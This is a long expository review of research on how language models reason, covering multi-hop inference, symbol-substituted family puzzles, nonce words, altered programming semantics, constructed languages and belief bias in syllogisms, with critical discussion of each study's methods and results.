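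The proof needs a symmetry condition, which for these variables means that P(C=1|B=1) and P(C=1|B=0) add up to 1. The strict inequality also fails when the true probability is exactly even, since both estimates are then correct. A more serious limitation is that the second term of R(q) forces an even guess on every pair the model hasn't seen together, and most of the result follows from that. A real network might work out the connection between A and C from A–B and B–C without writing anything about B, and then the gap would be smaller or absent. The experiments are therefore needed to show whether there is a gap in practice.

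### What the transformers learned

After training on local samples, both free and scaffolded generation had lower errors on the held-out pairs than direct prediction. Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, even though in about a quarter of its runs the variables it produced failed to capture all the influence between the pair. However, Prystawski and colleagues note that a scaffold generally had only one or two variables, so the chains were short.

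Reasoning through irrelevant variables gave about the same error as predicting the answer directly, so in this setting the benefit came from the content of the steps rather than the extra computation. This differs from the experiments where strings of dots could replace readable steps.

In the control conditions, intermediate steps didn't produce this benefit. The transformers trained on the wrong neighbourhoods did particularly badly. Their estimates were close to how often the target was 1 overall, whatever the observed variable's value. The theorem doesn't predict this, because its ideal model falls back on a probability of one half.

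The transformers also did not need steps for strongly related pairs they had seen together, because direct prediction was almost perfect for those pairs. In the fully observed condition, free generation made the estimates worse, probably because sampling the intermediate values adds noise. The noise also affected held-out pairs, where generating steps gave a higher error than direct prediction with only one or two runs and a lower error only when more than three were averaged. Comparing these results with a chatbot's therefore calls for caution, because a chatbot often writes a single chain of thought.

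Prystawski and colleagues also compared how much training data each approach needed. They gave one transformer fully observed samples with no pairs held out, so that it could learn every relation directly. Free generation with local samples needed about 200 million tokens to reach the accuracy that direct prediction reached after about 650 million, but it used more computation for each answer. With more training, direct prediction could overtake free generation.

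These results support the semantic account by showing that the arrangement of related facts in text can make step-by-step inference useful. The transformer only had to learn local relations, not a separate rule for chaining them. The software's ordinary loop chained them by adding each predicted value to the text before the next prediction. This worked even though a name like X42 carries no meaning.

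X42 lacks meaning only at the start of training. The transformer then learns how X42 relates to its neighbours, and according to the semantic account, models use learned relations of this kind. A symbol that appears for the first time in a prompt has no such relations. The same mechanism could therefore succeed with X42 in this experiment and fail with the bare symbols that Tang and colleagues put in place of familiar relations.

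The results give less support to the procedure account, since the samples contained no arguments or worked problems. Its defenders can reply that the samples did demonstrate a format for answering, if not a method of inference. Each sample named its last variable at the top, under the label "target", then listed the values of other variables and ended with the target's value. Free generation uses the same layout. Ordinary web pages rarely state a question and then list the relevant facts before the answer.

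### Inference without written steps

Direct prediction on the held-out pairs was also better after local training than in the other conditions. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that a transformer often trained on A with B and B with C may learn to associate A with C in its weights. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies how transformers learn to make this kind of inference without writing out the steps.

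The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own meaningless token. A fact links two entities, as in "Ann's teacher is Ben". A two-hop question combines two facts. If Ben's employer is Cora, the answer to "Who is the employer of Ann's teacher?" is Cora, and the network must answer without writing "Ben" first. In training, 38,000 of the 40,000 facts appeared both alone and in two-hop questions. The other 2,000, called isolated facts here, appeared only alone.

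Learning went through three stages. The network first memorised the facts and the training questions but could answer few new questions. It then began to answer new questions that combined facts from the set of 38,000, so it was doing more than retrieving stored answers. Much later, it learned to answer questions that used an isolated fact in the first hop, but it never learned to answer those that used one in the second.

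Ye and colleagues took some of the other facts and removed every training question that used them in the second hop, while leaving them in the first hop. The network then consistently failed new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, while its performance on other questions didn't change. It also learned to use facts in the second hop earlier if they appeared there more often in training. Even after seeing more than 270,000 examples of two-hop questions, the network could use a fact in the second hop only if it had seen that fact there in training.

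This is hard to reconcile with a general rule like "take the entity from the first hop and look up the second relation", because a network with that rule could use any fact it knew in either position. Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated facts in the first hop "illusory". A transformer reads from left to right, so after "Ann" and "teacher" its internal activity is the same whether or not another relation follows. Learning single facts therefore shapes the activity that two-hop questions use in the first hop, but it doesn't help in the same way with the second. When Ye and colleagues removed the 38,000 facts as standalone items and kept only the isolated ones, the network could no longer use isolated facts in the first hop either.

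Writing the intermediate step should avoid the problem, although they didn't test this. Once the network has written "Ben", it needs only a single hop to find Ben's employer, and it can use the fact in the form it learned. If so, chains of thought would help even a network that has learned both facts perfectly.

Ye and colleagues also looked for the missing entity inside the network. They copied the network's activity at the first relation in one question into the same place in another question. If that activity represents Ben, the network should answer the second question as if its first hop had led to Ben. It did so mainly when the copied activity came from the middle layers, and hardly at all during the memorisation stage.

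A method that converts internal activity directly into a token could already identify the intermediate entity 92% of the time during memorisation, when the network couldn't yet answer new questions. The geometry of that activity changed at the later stages. At first, the activity for Ben varied with the question. As the network learned to answer new combinations, the activities for the same entity gathered into a tight cluster. The activities produced by isolated facts joined the cluster later, as the network learned to use those facts in the first hop.

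The researchers conclude that clustering is necessary for this kind of inference but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it isn't sufficient, because the clusters formed early, while accuracy was still rising, both with three-hop questions and in a larger network with 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence that it is necessary is mostly that clustering and accuracy rose together. Both also stayed low for questions that began with an isolated fact when such facts made up half or more of the total. But the researchers didn't break up the clusters directly to see whether the reasoning failed.

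The clusters roughly fit the semantic account, since the network came to represent an entity consistently through its relations to others. But a rule also needs a stable representation to operate on, so the clusters alone don't favour either account.

### From invented worlds to web text

Toy experiments like these can show that a certain arrangement of data is enough to produce an effect, but not that it produces the effect in a commercial model, whose training text also contains explanations, textbooks and worked solutions. Prystawski and colleagues limit their claims to simple worlds of fixed variables and to prompts without examples of reasoning. Their experiment doesn't require a transformer to apply what it learned to a new variable, as a person who has learned what an aunt is applies the word to a new family. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary guidance" about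 large models.

One obvious difference is the amount of practice. Ye and colleagues used about seven two-hop questions for every standalone fact. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports a minimum ratio of about 3.6 for each relation in GPT-2-style models, and says that faster learning can require a ratio of up to 18. Ye and colleagues think connected facts are probably more common than isolated ones in real text, but they give no count.

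Models need far more training questions to learn longer chains of facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sentences about invented people. In their larger dataset, 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took 200,000 and four hops took 2 million. Most of this growth came from the number of possible combinations of relations. When only one relation could appear in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well. Web text is unlikely to contain that many examples of every kind of combination, which is another reason for having models write down their steps.

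*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) provides some evidence from a model trained on ordinary text. Researchers taught invented facts to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. When the two facts needed to answer a question appeared in separate training documents, the model completely failed to combine them without writing out its steps. It succeeded when the facts appeared in the same document or together in the prompt.

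This fits the locality hypothesis well, since the model's success depended on how the facts were arranged. However, a document that contains both facts also contains both the first and last entities, so the model may have learned a direct association between them. Such an association can't explain its success when the facts appeared only in the prompt.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) changed the chain of thought instead of the training data, giving models written rationales with the words scrambled to different degrees. Rationales with their words in random order still provided a large part of the benefit. Keeping short runs of words intact, often just three, recovered much of the rest, while the order of the sentences mattered little. These results are what we would expect if models mainly use local associations, but the locality here is within the rationale,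 and the study doesn't show where the associations came from. The results also don't count against chaining, because a finished rationale already contains the intermediate facts, so the model doesn't have to produce them in order.

The best way to connect toy results to real models is to look for the same mechanism in both. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) did this for analogies. In small transformers, the ability to draw analogies depended partly on whether the network represented matching relations with similar geometry, and the same trends appeared in pretrained language models. Researchers could test the locality hypothesis on a model whose pretraining text is public, starting by counting how often pairs of concepts appear together in that text. If the hypothesis is right, writing out intermediate steps should help the model most on questions about pairs that rarely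 appear together but are connected through concepts that often appear with each of them. It should help much less with pairs that the text discusses together, even if the questions are equally hard for people.

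## Reasoning problems with the meaningful words replaced

Tang and colleagues tested the semantic account directly by giving models problems about families in two versions, one with the ordinary words for family relations and one with symbols in their place. Unlike those of X42, these symbols' relations to each other were given only in the prompt.

### Family trees without family words

The problems came from an artificial dataset called Symbolic Tree. Tang and colleagues used ten family trees from it, each with 26 people. The basic facts state only who is male or female and who is whose parent. Another 28 rules define the remaining relations, from "mother" to "second cousin". In logical notation, the rule for aunts is

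parentOf(B, A) ∧ parentOf(B, C) ∧ parentOf(C, D) ∧ female(A) → auntOf(A, D).

In other words, if A and C share a parent, C has a child D, and A is female, then A is D's aunt. In the symbol version, "female" became r2, "parent" became r3 and "aunt" became r12:

r3(B, A) ∧ r3(B, C) ∧ r3(C, D) ∧ r2(A) → r12(A, D).

The people's names stayed the same. The prompt didn't explain what r3 stood for, but applying the rules mechanically wouldn't require that information.

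The model did three tasks. In deduction, it read facts and rules and judged whether a new statement was true. Half of the statements were false, so guessing scored about 50%. In induction, the model read facts and a template and wrote the rule behind the facts. Its answer counted as correct only if it matched the original rule exactly. In abduction, the model explained a given fact by picking out the rule and the basic facts that prove it. Some prompts contained worked examples (few-shot) and others didn't (zero-shot).

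GPT-4, the stronger of the two main models, scored as follows.

| Task and prompt | Words | Symbols | Random guessing | Non-neural program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction, few-shot chain of thought | 91.1% | 67.6% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Induction, zero-shot | 52.5% | 9.28% | 3.57% | 57.1% |
| Abduction, few-shot chain of thought | 69.2% | 44.2% | – | 100% |

In deduction, GPT-4 scored 41 percentage points above chance with words and 17.5 points above it with symbols, so it kept a little over two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. For this task, the result favours the middle version of the semantic account, that most of the ability depends on meaning. ChatGPT did worse, scoring 67% with words and at most 56% with symbols.

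For deduction and abduction, the gap between words and symbols was widest with worked examples. Without examples or a chain of thought, GPT-4's abduction scores were almost equal (27.3% with words and 25.0% with symbols). Adding worked examples to prompts that already asked for step-by-step reasoning raised abduction from 33.4% to 69.2% with words, but only from 31.2% to 44.2% with symbols. This difference is hard to explain with the procedure account alone, because the examples demonstrated the same method in both versions.

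### What the words contributed

In a separate comparison, removing the rules from the prompt barely changed GPT-4's accuracy at deduction with words, which was 90.4% without them and 90.0% with them. GPT-4 evidently didn't need a definition of "aunt" to use the word correctly. The two versions therefore tested different abilities, because a model could solve the word version using what it had learned about families in training, but could solve the symbol version only by applying the rules in the prompt.

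An apparent mistake in the materials makes the result harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues wrote the word version in English sentences, and every English rule in the appendix ends with the wrong letter. The rule for sisters, for example, has premises about A, B and C but concludes that A is the sister of D. The logical notation used for the symbol version has the right letters. A sample answer suggests that the prompts contained the faulty sentences. The facts stated that Emilia was Alina's parent and that Alina was Lea's parent. When the prompt included the rules, the model cited one about A being the granddaughter of D and did not conclude that Lea was Emilia's granddaughter. Without the rules, it answered correctly. If all the English prompts had this error, GPT-4 reached 91% with rules that didn't work, presumably without using them. That would strengthen the evidence that it relied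 on the words, but leave unknown whether correct rules would have helped.

Knowledge of families also inflated the induction scores. On one family tree, GPT-4 produced 15 of the 28 rules when the facts were given in words and 6 when they were given in symbols. With words but no facts, it produced 10, which can't be induction because it had nothing to generalise from.

Tang and colleagues then shuffled the words so that they contradicted common sense, with "parent" becoming "brother" and "female" becoming "male". GPT-4's deduction score fell to 73.4%, still above the 67.6% it scored with bare symbols. They write that models did worse with misleading words than with symbols, but that was true of ChatGPT and not of GPT-4. If learned meanings controlled GPT-4's inferences, wrong meanings should have lowered its score more than having no meanings did.

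The most important limit on the claim comes from ProofWriter, another artificial dataset, whose facts and rules are arbitrary. A typical fact is that the cow needs the bear, and a typical rule is that anyone who is round likes the squirrel. Tang and colleagues replaced the nouns and adjectives with codes, so that the cow became e14. Without worked examples, ChatGPT scored 69.0% with words and 69.1% with codes on one-step problems, and 51.4% with words and 52.8% with codes on five-step problems. When it wrote a chain of thought, it did better with the codes than with the words.

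So words helped only where they brought useful knowledge. Ordinary text contains a lot about aunts, but nothing about whether a round cow likes squirrels. This result fits the semantic account, but it also fits the memory account, since sentences that define an aunt as a parent's sister are common. The comparison is also imperfect because the codes replaced the nouns and adjectives but not verbs such as "likes" and "needs". In the family problems, replacing only the people's names lowered ChatGPT's deduction score from 69.3% to 63.6%, while replacing only the names of relations lowered it to 54.5%.

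### Other explanations for the gap

The unfamiliarity of the symbols doesn't explain much of the gap, because ChatGPT scored between 52% and 57% with every type of symbol. It did misread some of them, though. When Tang and colleagues used random letters in place of r1 and r2, ChatGPT kept turning them into words. It read "ntoea" as "not outgoing", "yufevh" as friendship and "atis" as "artist", and it rejected a statement containing "icers" on the grounds that David wasn't an ice skater. In these cases the symbols hadn't removed meaning, because the model had supplied a wrong one.

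The choice of format explains more of the gap between words and symbols. Tang and colleagues used whichever format worked better for each version, which was English for words and logical notation for symbols. In zero-shot deduction on one tree, ChatGPT scored 69.3% with words and 52.6% with symbols. When both versions used logical notation, it scored 61.4% with words and 52.6% with symbols, so the gap shrank by about half.

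The length of the prompts mattered most for induction. When Tang and colleagues removed the irrelevant facts, ChatGPT's score with symbols rose from 7.14% to 67.9%, compared with 25% on the same tree with words and the full list of facts. Selecting the facts does part of the task for the model, but the increase suggests that ChatGPT mainly struggled to find the relevant facts among the symbols. Removing irrelevant facts barely helped with deduction. In abduction, long prompts seem to have hidden an effect of meaning. GPT-4 scored 59.8% with words and 46.7% with symbols on smaller trees, but about 32% with both on a larger one. ChatGPT scored below 10% on the smaller trees and did slightly better with symbols than with words.

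The induction result has another problem, which is that scoring required an exact match, so a rule logically equivalent to the original but different in form counted as wrong. Even AMIE+, a program designed to find rules in data, scored only 57.1%, so GPT-4's 52.5% with words was better than it looks.

Together, these problems badly weaken the induction result. They cast less doubt on GPT-4's deduction gap, although the deduction checks on format and prompt length used only ChatGPT.

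### Newer models and invented words

Both models date from 2023, and a similar recent test produced much higher scores. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) used 500 small family problems, each in two versions. One version of a problem says that Julia is female, that Julia and Ben are siblings, and that Ben is a parent of Eric, then asks how Julia is related to Eric (she is his aunt). The other version has the same answer but defines nuk(x, y) as "x is a parent of y" and wug(x, y) as "x and y are siblings", and states the facts as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben).

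| Model | Words, immediate answer | Nonce words, immediate answer | Words, with reasoning | Nonce words, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

When the models had to answer immediately, all four did better with ordinary words than with nonce words. When they could first write up to 512 tokens of reasoning, the gap almost disappeared, mainly because the scores with nonce words rose. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's hosted flagship, had only a small gap when answering immediately, and most of it came from questions about great-aunts and great-uncles. The other three models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the strongest current systems would probably do at least as well.

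Some of the difficulty was in naming the answer rather than working it out. Half of Qwen3.8-27B's immediate answers to the nonce version weren't on the list of accepted terms. Many were short kinship words such as "grandchild", where the accepted answer also specified a gender. In a follow-up with harder problems and no reasoning, Gemma 4 31B scored 35.6 points lower with nonce words. Listing the 15 permitted answers in the prompt reduced the gap to 4 points, and asking for a coded letter instead of a word reduced it to 0.4. Listing the answers reversed the gap for Qwen3.8-27B, which then did better with nonce words.

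High scores on this test don't refute the semantic account, because the prompts define the nonce words in English. A model can translate "wug" back into "sibling" and solve the familiar problem. Pashby tried to rule this out by telling models not to translate, but they translated anyway. Tang and colleagues didn't define their symbols, but a strong model could probably infer the meanings. Their prompts applied r2 to Laura, Claudia and Elena, and r1 to Elias and Thomas, so r2 fairly obviously means "female" and r1 "male". A current model might well recognise a family tree and continue as if the prompt had used the ordinary words.

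Another puzzle provides direct evidence of this kind of recognition. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, after renaming its actions and properties. When the new names were random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld and mapped the strings back to the usual actions. Its reasoning then took about 2,000 tokens instead of 15,000 to 20,000. So even with meaningless symbols, a model may not be working from the rules alone. It may recognise the structure of a problem it has seen many times, which the memory account would also predict.

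### Symbols that already mean something else

When the new names were real words, QwQ-32B did not recognise Blocksworld, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the words chosen. Accuracy was lowest when the words suggested reversible actions, such as "open" and "close", or formed a coherent story about something else, such as gardening or a court case. It was higher when the words didn't fit together.

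*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that had to work out the state of a game several steps ahead. Renaming the symbols in the game's rules lowered their scores only mildly. Scores fell most when the new names were ordinary dictionary words and least when they were random strings. On the rule account, the models should have done about equally well with all of these names.

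*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in simple addition. Each prompt gave a table that assigned a word or string to each digit and to the plus and equals signs, then a sum in that code. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =, so the correct answer was 40896 and the tempting wrong answer was "Paris". The study compared five types of code: random letters, unrelated words, statements, requests for a longer text, and questions with a one-word answer. Each type had five sums, which each model attempted ten times.

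With random letters, all four models got at least 94% of the sums right. GPT-4o's score fell to 90% with unrelated words, 82% with statements, 60% with requests and 40% with questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 made mistakes only on the questions, where it scored 94% and the rest of the time answered the question instead of doing the sum. On the questions, DeepSeek's v3 fell to 88% and its reasoning model r1 fell to 40%.

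The size of the effect is uncertain. The published scores for r1 and GPT-4o are identical for all four types of code made of real words, which would be an unlikely coincidence and may be an error. Some of the questions also contained the phrase "answer in one word", which could make a model less likely to write out its working, as De Leeuw and colleagues partly acknowledge. They conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities, but o1's near-perfect scores are hard to reconcile with that. A more defensible conclusion is that the ordinary meanings of words interfered with some models' answers, even when the models had correctly identified the task as a sum.

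The best evidence about rules that conflict with training comes from computer programs, because a programming language's rules specify exactly what each step does. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, along with its complete formal rules, and asked for the final values of the variables. They then changed the rules in two ways. The swapped version exchanged the meanings of familiar symbols, so + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". The new-symbol version replaced the familiar operators and keywords with characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script. In a separate multiple-choice test, most of the models read the formal notation almost perfectly.

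These are the scores of five of the models on 162 short programs adapted from human-written code, with the rules in one of two notations.

| Model | Normal rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

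Swapping the symbols hurt performance far more than replacing them. The semantic account predicts this if the learned meaning of + interferes with the new definition. A chain of thought raised Llama's score by about 50 points under the normal rules but didn't help with swapped symbols. But Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly as the rule account predicts.

The comparison is imperfect because a program in new symbols still does what its programmer intended. A model that recognises, say, a search for the largest number can therefore guess the result. A program with swapped symbols computes something else, often something pointless, so recognising the original program doesn't help. The notation of the rules also made a large difference for some models. QwQ scored 7% with swapped symbols in one notation and 71% in the other, so the lower score can't be due to a fixed inability to override the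 usual meaning of +.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with long programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with the normal rules, 39% with swapped symbols and 47% with new ones. It scored slightly higher (73%) when the prompt left out the formal rules. The choice of symbols would not affect a system that applied the rules mechanically, however long the program. Perhaps the model could set aside the usual meanings for a few dozen steps but went back to them over a longer run, or perhaps unfamiliar symbols made each step a little less reliable and the errors accumulated.

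A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), made the task easier. Models only had to decide whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as division by zero, and to name the rule it broke. The study also used new symbols that were each a single token, because the Albanian characters had made the programs many tokens longer. Open coding models still did especially poorly, whether the symbols were swapped or new. This suggests that neither long answers nor awkward characters were the main cause of the earlier failures, at least in open models.

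Since 2023, scores on problems without familiar words have risen a great deal, and the best models can override familiar meanings in short problems. One possible explanation is that they have acquired more general rules. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* argues that, in everyday causal reasoning, better models don't necessarily have more abstract representations and may instead have learned to form abstractions that suit the task.

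### Recovering meaning from nonsense

If models depended entirely on associations between known words, they should fail when most of the words are new. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested this by replacing most or all of the content words in a text with random nonsense strings, keeping the grammatical words and endings, and asking models to translate the result into normal English. A model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk".

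The grammar shows that "dwushed" is a past-tense verb and "zawk" is a noun, which "ghanc" probably describes. But thousands of English sentences fit this pattern, and a model can't choose among them from the grammar of one sentence. It needs clues from the surrounding text, such as which nonsense words recur and what else happens to a zawk. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe this as pattern matching and consider its power the surprising part.

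Constructed languages provide a stricter test, because a model can't succeed by finding a plausible English original. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tested whether five models (GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode) could read descriptions of invented languages and then use those languages. The prompts contained no examples, and each model produced 50 answers per language. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

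One experiment gave models a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. A control prompt included the list but asked for a story in ordinary English. The other prompt described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's stories, the listed pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs after the control prompt and 57% after the new-language prompt. For OLMo, the figures were 0.6% and 71%. Both prompts included the list, so exposure to the pairs alone can't explain the difference. Llama hardly used the pairs after either prompt. It was the only base model, so the ability to follow such a description may depend heavily on post-training, though the models also differed in other ways.

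In another experiment, five models had to add a second, irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the prompt also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main one, all five chose less similar pairs. The result is modest, but it goes against the pattern of ordinary text, in which neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages, each with about 15 or more interacting rules. In one task, the tense endings changed places. The ending -qw marked the past in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it would give the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but merely reusing material from the prompt would also achieve this. A second translation task avoided this problem by requiring answers made mostly of numerals and punctuation,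 with no characters in common with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65 and occasionally produced a perfect translation. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had medians of 0.

These results count strongly against the idea that models only link words that often occur together. "Zawk" doesn't usually occur with any particular words, and the correct numeral translations would be very improbable as ordinary text. To succeed, a model has to use word order, word endings, or the content of an instruction. Some evidence from inside the networks also suggests that sensitivity to grammar doesn't depend on familiar words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the components involved in judging whether English sentences are grammatical overlap significantly with those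 that models use for nonsense sentences.

This is still far from using abstract rules of inference. Models learn from text how English sentences fit together, just as they learn which words go with "chair". A model that turns "zawk" into "chair" can then use everything it has learned about chairs, much like the models that translated "wug" into "sibling", or ChatGPT when it interpreted "atis" as "artist". A good translation also only has to be plausible, while a deduction has to be valid. The constructed languages do require exact rules, but the prompt states those rules in ordinary English, and only one of the five configurations could follow the hardest set even moderately well. A more direct test of abstract rules would use nonce words in an argument whose validity depends only on its form, so that guessing the words' meanings would not help.

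## Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Syllogisms offer such a test. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate terms using "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Validity depends only on the syllogism's form, so "All blargs are zimons, and all glorps are blargs, so all glorps are zimons" is valid even though its nouns mean nothing. A conclusion is believable if it fits what people know about the world. Validity and believability can vary independently, as in these examples from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

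| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The arguments in each row have the same form. The invalid ones fail because a thing can need water without being a flower, or oxygen without being an insect.

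The rule account predicts that a model will judge both arguments in a row alike, and will get all four right if its rules are correct. The semantic account predicts that it will judge the robin and mouse arguments correctly, but will wrongly reject the whale argument because whales don't walk and wrongly accept the rose argument because roses are flowers. The memory account predicts the same two errors for newly written arguments, since texts often state that roses are flowers and rarely that whales walk. If the rose argument appeared in a logic textbook, however, the model might remember the verdict. The procedure account predicts that a model that follows a method such as drawing overlapping circles will get all four right, and that any errors will depend on how hard the argument's form is. The robin and mouse arguments therefore do little to distinguish the accounts, because every account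 predicts the correct answer.

### People and the models of 2023

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) made the standard comparison with people in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They tested Google's Chinchilla and three versions of its PaLM 2, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems to reduce the risk that the models had already seen them. They gave the same problems to 625 people in Britain, and later recruited 360 more for a repeat of the hardest task.

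On syllogisms, the people and all five models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. The main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which people did about 90% of the time in a 1983 experiment. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 judged mostly by believability. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models accepted most of the valid arguments but also many invalid ones. On simple comparisons of size, content had no significant effect on accuracy.

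When the arguments used made-up words, beliefs about the content could neither help nor mislead the models. The PaLM models still responded fairly well to the form of the argument, which suggests that some of their ability doesn't depend on familiar words. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call every argument with made-up words valid.

The hardest task was the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, since a 7 with D on the back would break it. People often choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", 25 and 16.

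All five models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the difference was only marginally significant for two. The people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% of them beat chance, but only on realistic rules.

Some models, however, did better on rules with nonce words, like "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope", than on arbitrary rules about real words, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions. The semantic account predicts the opposite. It may have been easier to tell whether a card fit the terms of a nonce rule, because "less bem" is obviously not "more bem", whereas a reader has to notice that "shoes" is plural. But the models did this about equally well in all versions, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

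Base models and models with post-training showed similar content effects, so the bias seems to come from pretraining. Changing the instructions or adding worked examples didn't remove it. The scoring method mattered more. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much each problem raised the probability of each answer above a baseline. When they used the raw probabilities instead, several models classified every syllogism as valid. The other models still showed content effects.

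### Larger models and reasoning models

Poddar and colleagues gave 14 newer models 160 arguments, mostly syllogisms. They started with 40 in ordinary words, then made versions with nonce words, with the premises in reverse order, and with both changes. Six models got more than 95% right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% right, and its verdicts on the ordinary and nonce versions agreed 99.2% of the time. The four most accurate models scored less than two percentage points higher when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted.

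Across all 14 models, the average gap was 10.8 points, but that figure is unreliable because Poddar and colleagues counted all the nonce-word conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 78% of the arguments in which validity and believability "agreed" were invalid, and 74% of those in which they "conflicted" were valid. A model that called every argument invalid would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest apparent bias, 47 points, but it rejected 84% of the valid arguments, so most of the gap probably came from a general tendency to reject arguments. This problem barely affects the near-perfect models, which made too few errors to have much bias.

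Near-perfect scores are strong evidence against the semantic account for this task, but they don't establish that a model has general rules of logic. Traditional logic recognises only 24 valid forms of syllogism, and textbooks list them. A model could recognise an argument's form and recall whether it is on the list. This method would work regardless of the argument's content, but it wouldn't help with other kinds of argument.

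Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) show the role of written reasoning more clearly in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. These are the accuracies of their two main models.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
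| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

When the models answered immediately, they made most of their errors where the semantic account predicts them, in the cells where believability and validity conflict. But a model that judged only by believability would have scored 0% in those cells, and the lowest score in them was 60.9%. Even the immediate answers therefore depended on both form and content.

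Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as the average advantage that believability gives when it points to the right answer. In symbols, where A is accuracy,

CE = ½[(A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable))].

A chain of thought reduced the effect of believability on the models' verdicts. On a scale where 1 means believability fully determines the verdict, the effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to almost nothing in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

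Reasoning step by step doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to reason this way often wrote logical-looking arguments for the verdict that matched the conclusion's believability. One relied on the fact that birds aren't cows. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, telling models to think step by step made no significant difference to accuracy.

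The bias extends to arguments about obligation and knowledge. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) report content effects in both deontic inferences, which concern what is obligatory or permitted, and epistemic inferences, which concern what is certain or possible. A deontic example is inferring that not littering is obligatory because littering is not permitted, and an epistemic one is inferring that something is possible because it is certain.

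On deontic problems with a single premise, GPT-4o scored 94% when the content fitted common sense, 87% with made-up words and 72% when the content contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Compared with made-up words, content that fitted common sense raised the score by 7 points and content that contradicted it lowered the score by 15. On deontic syllogisms, the scores were 83%, 73% and 79% in the same order, so GPT-4o did worst with made-up words.

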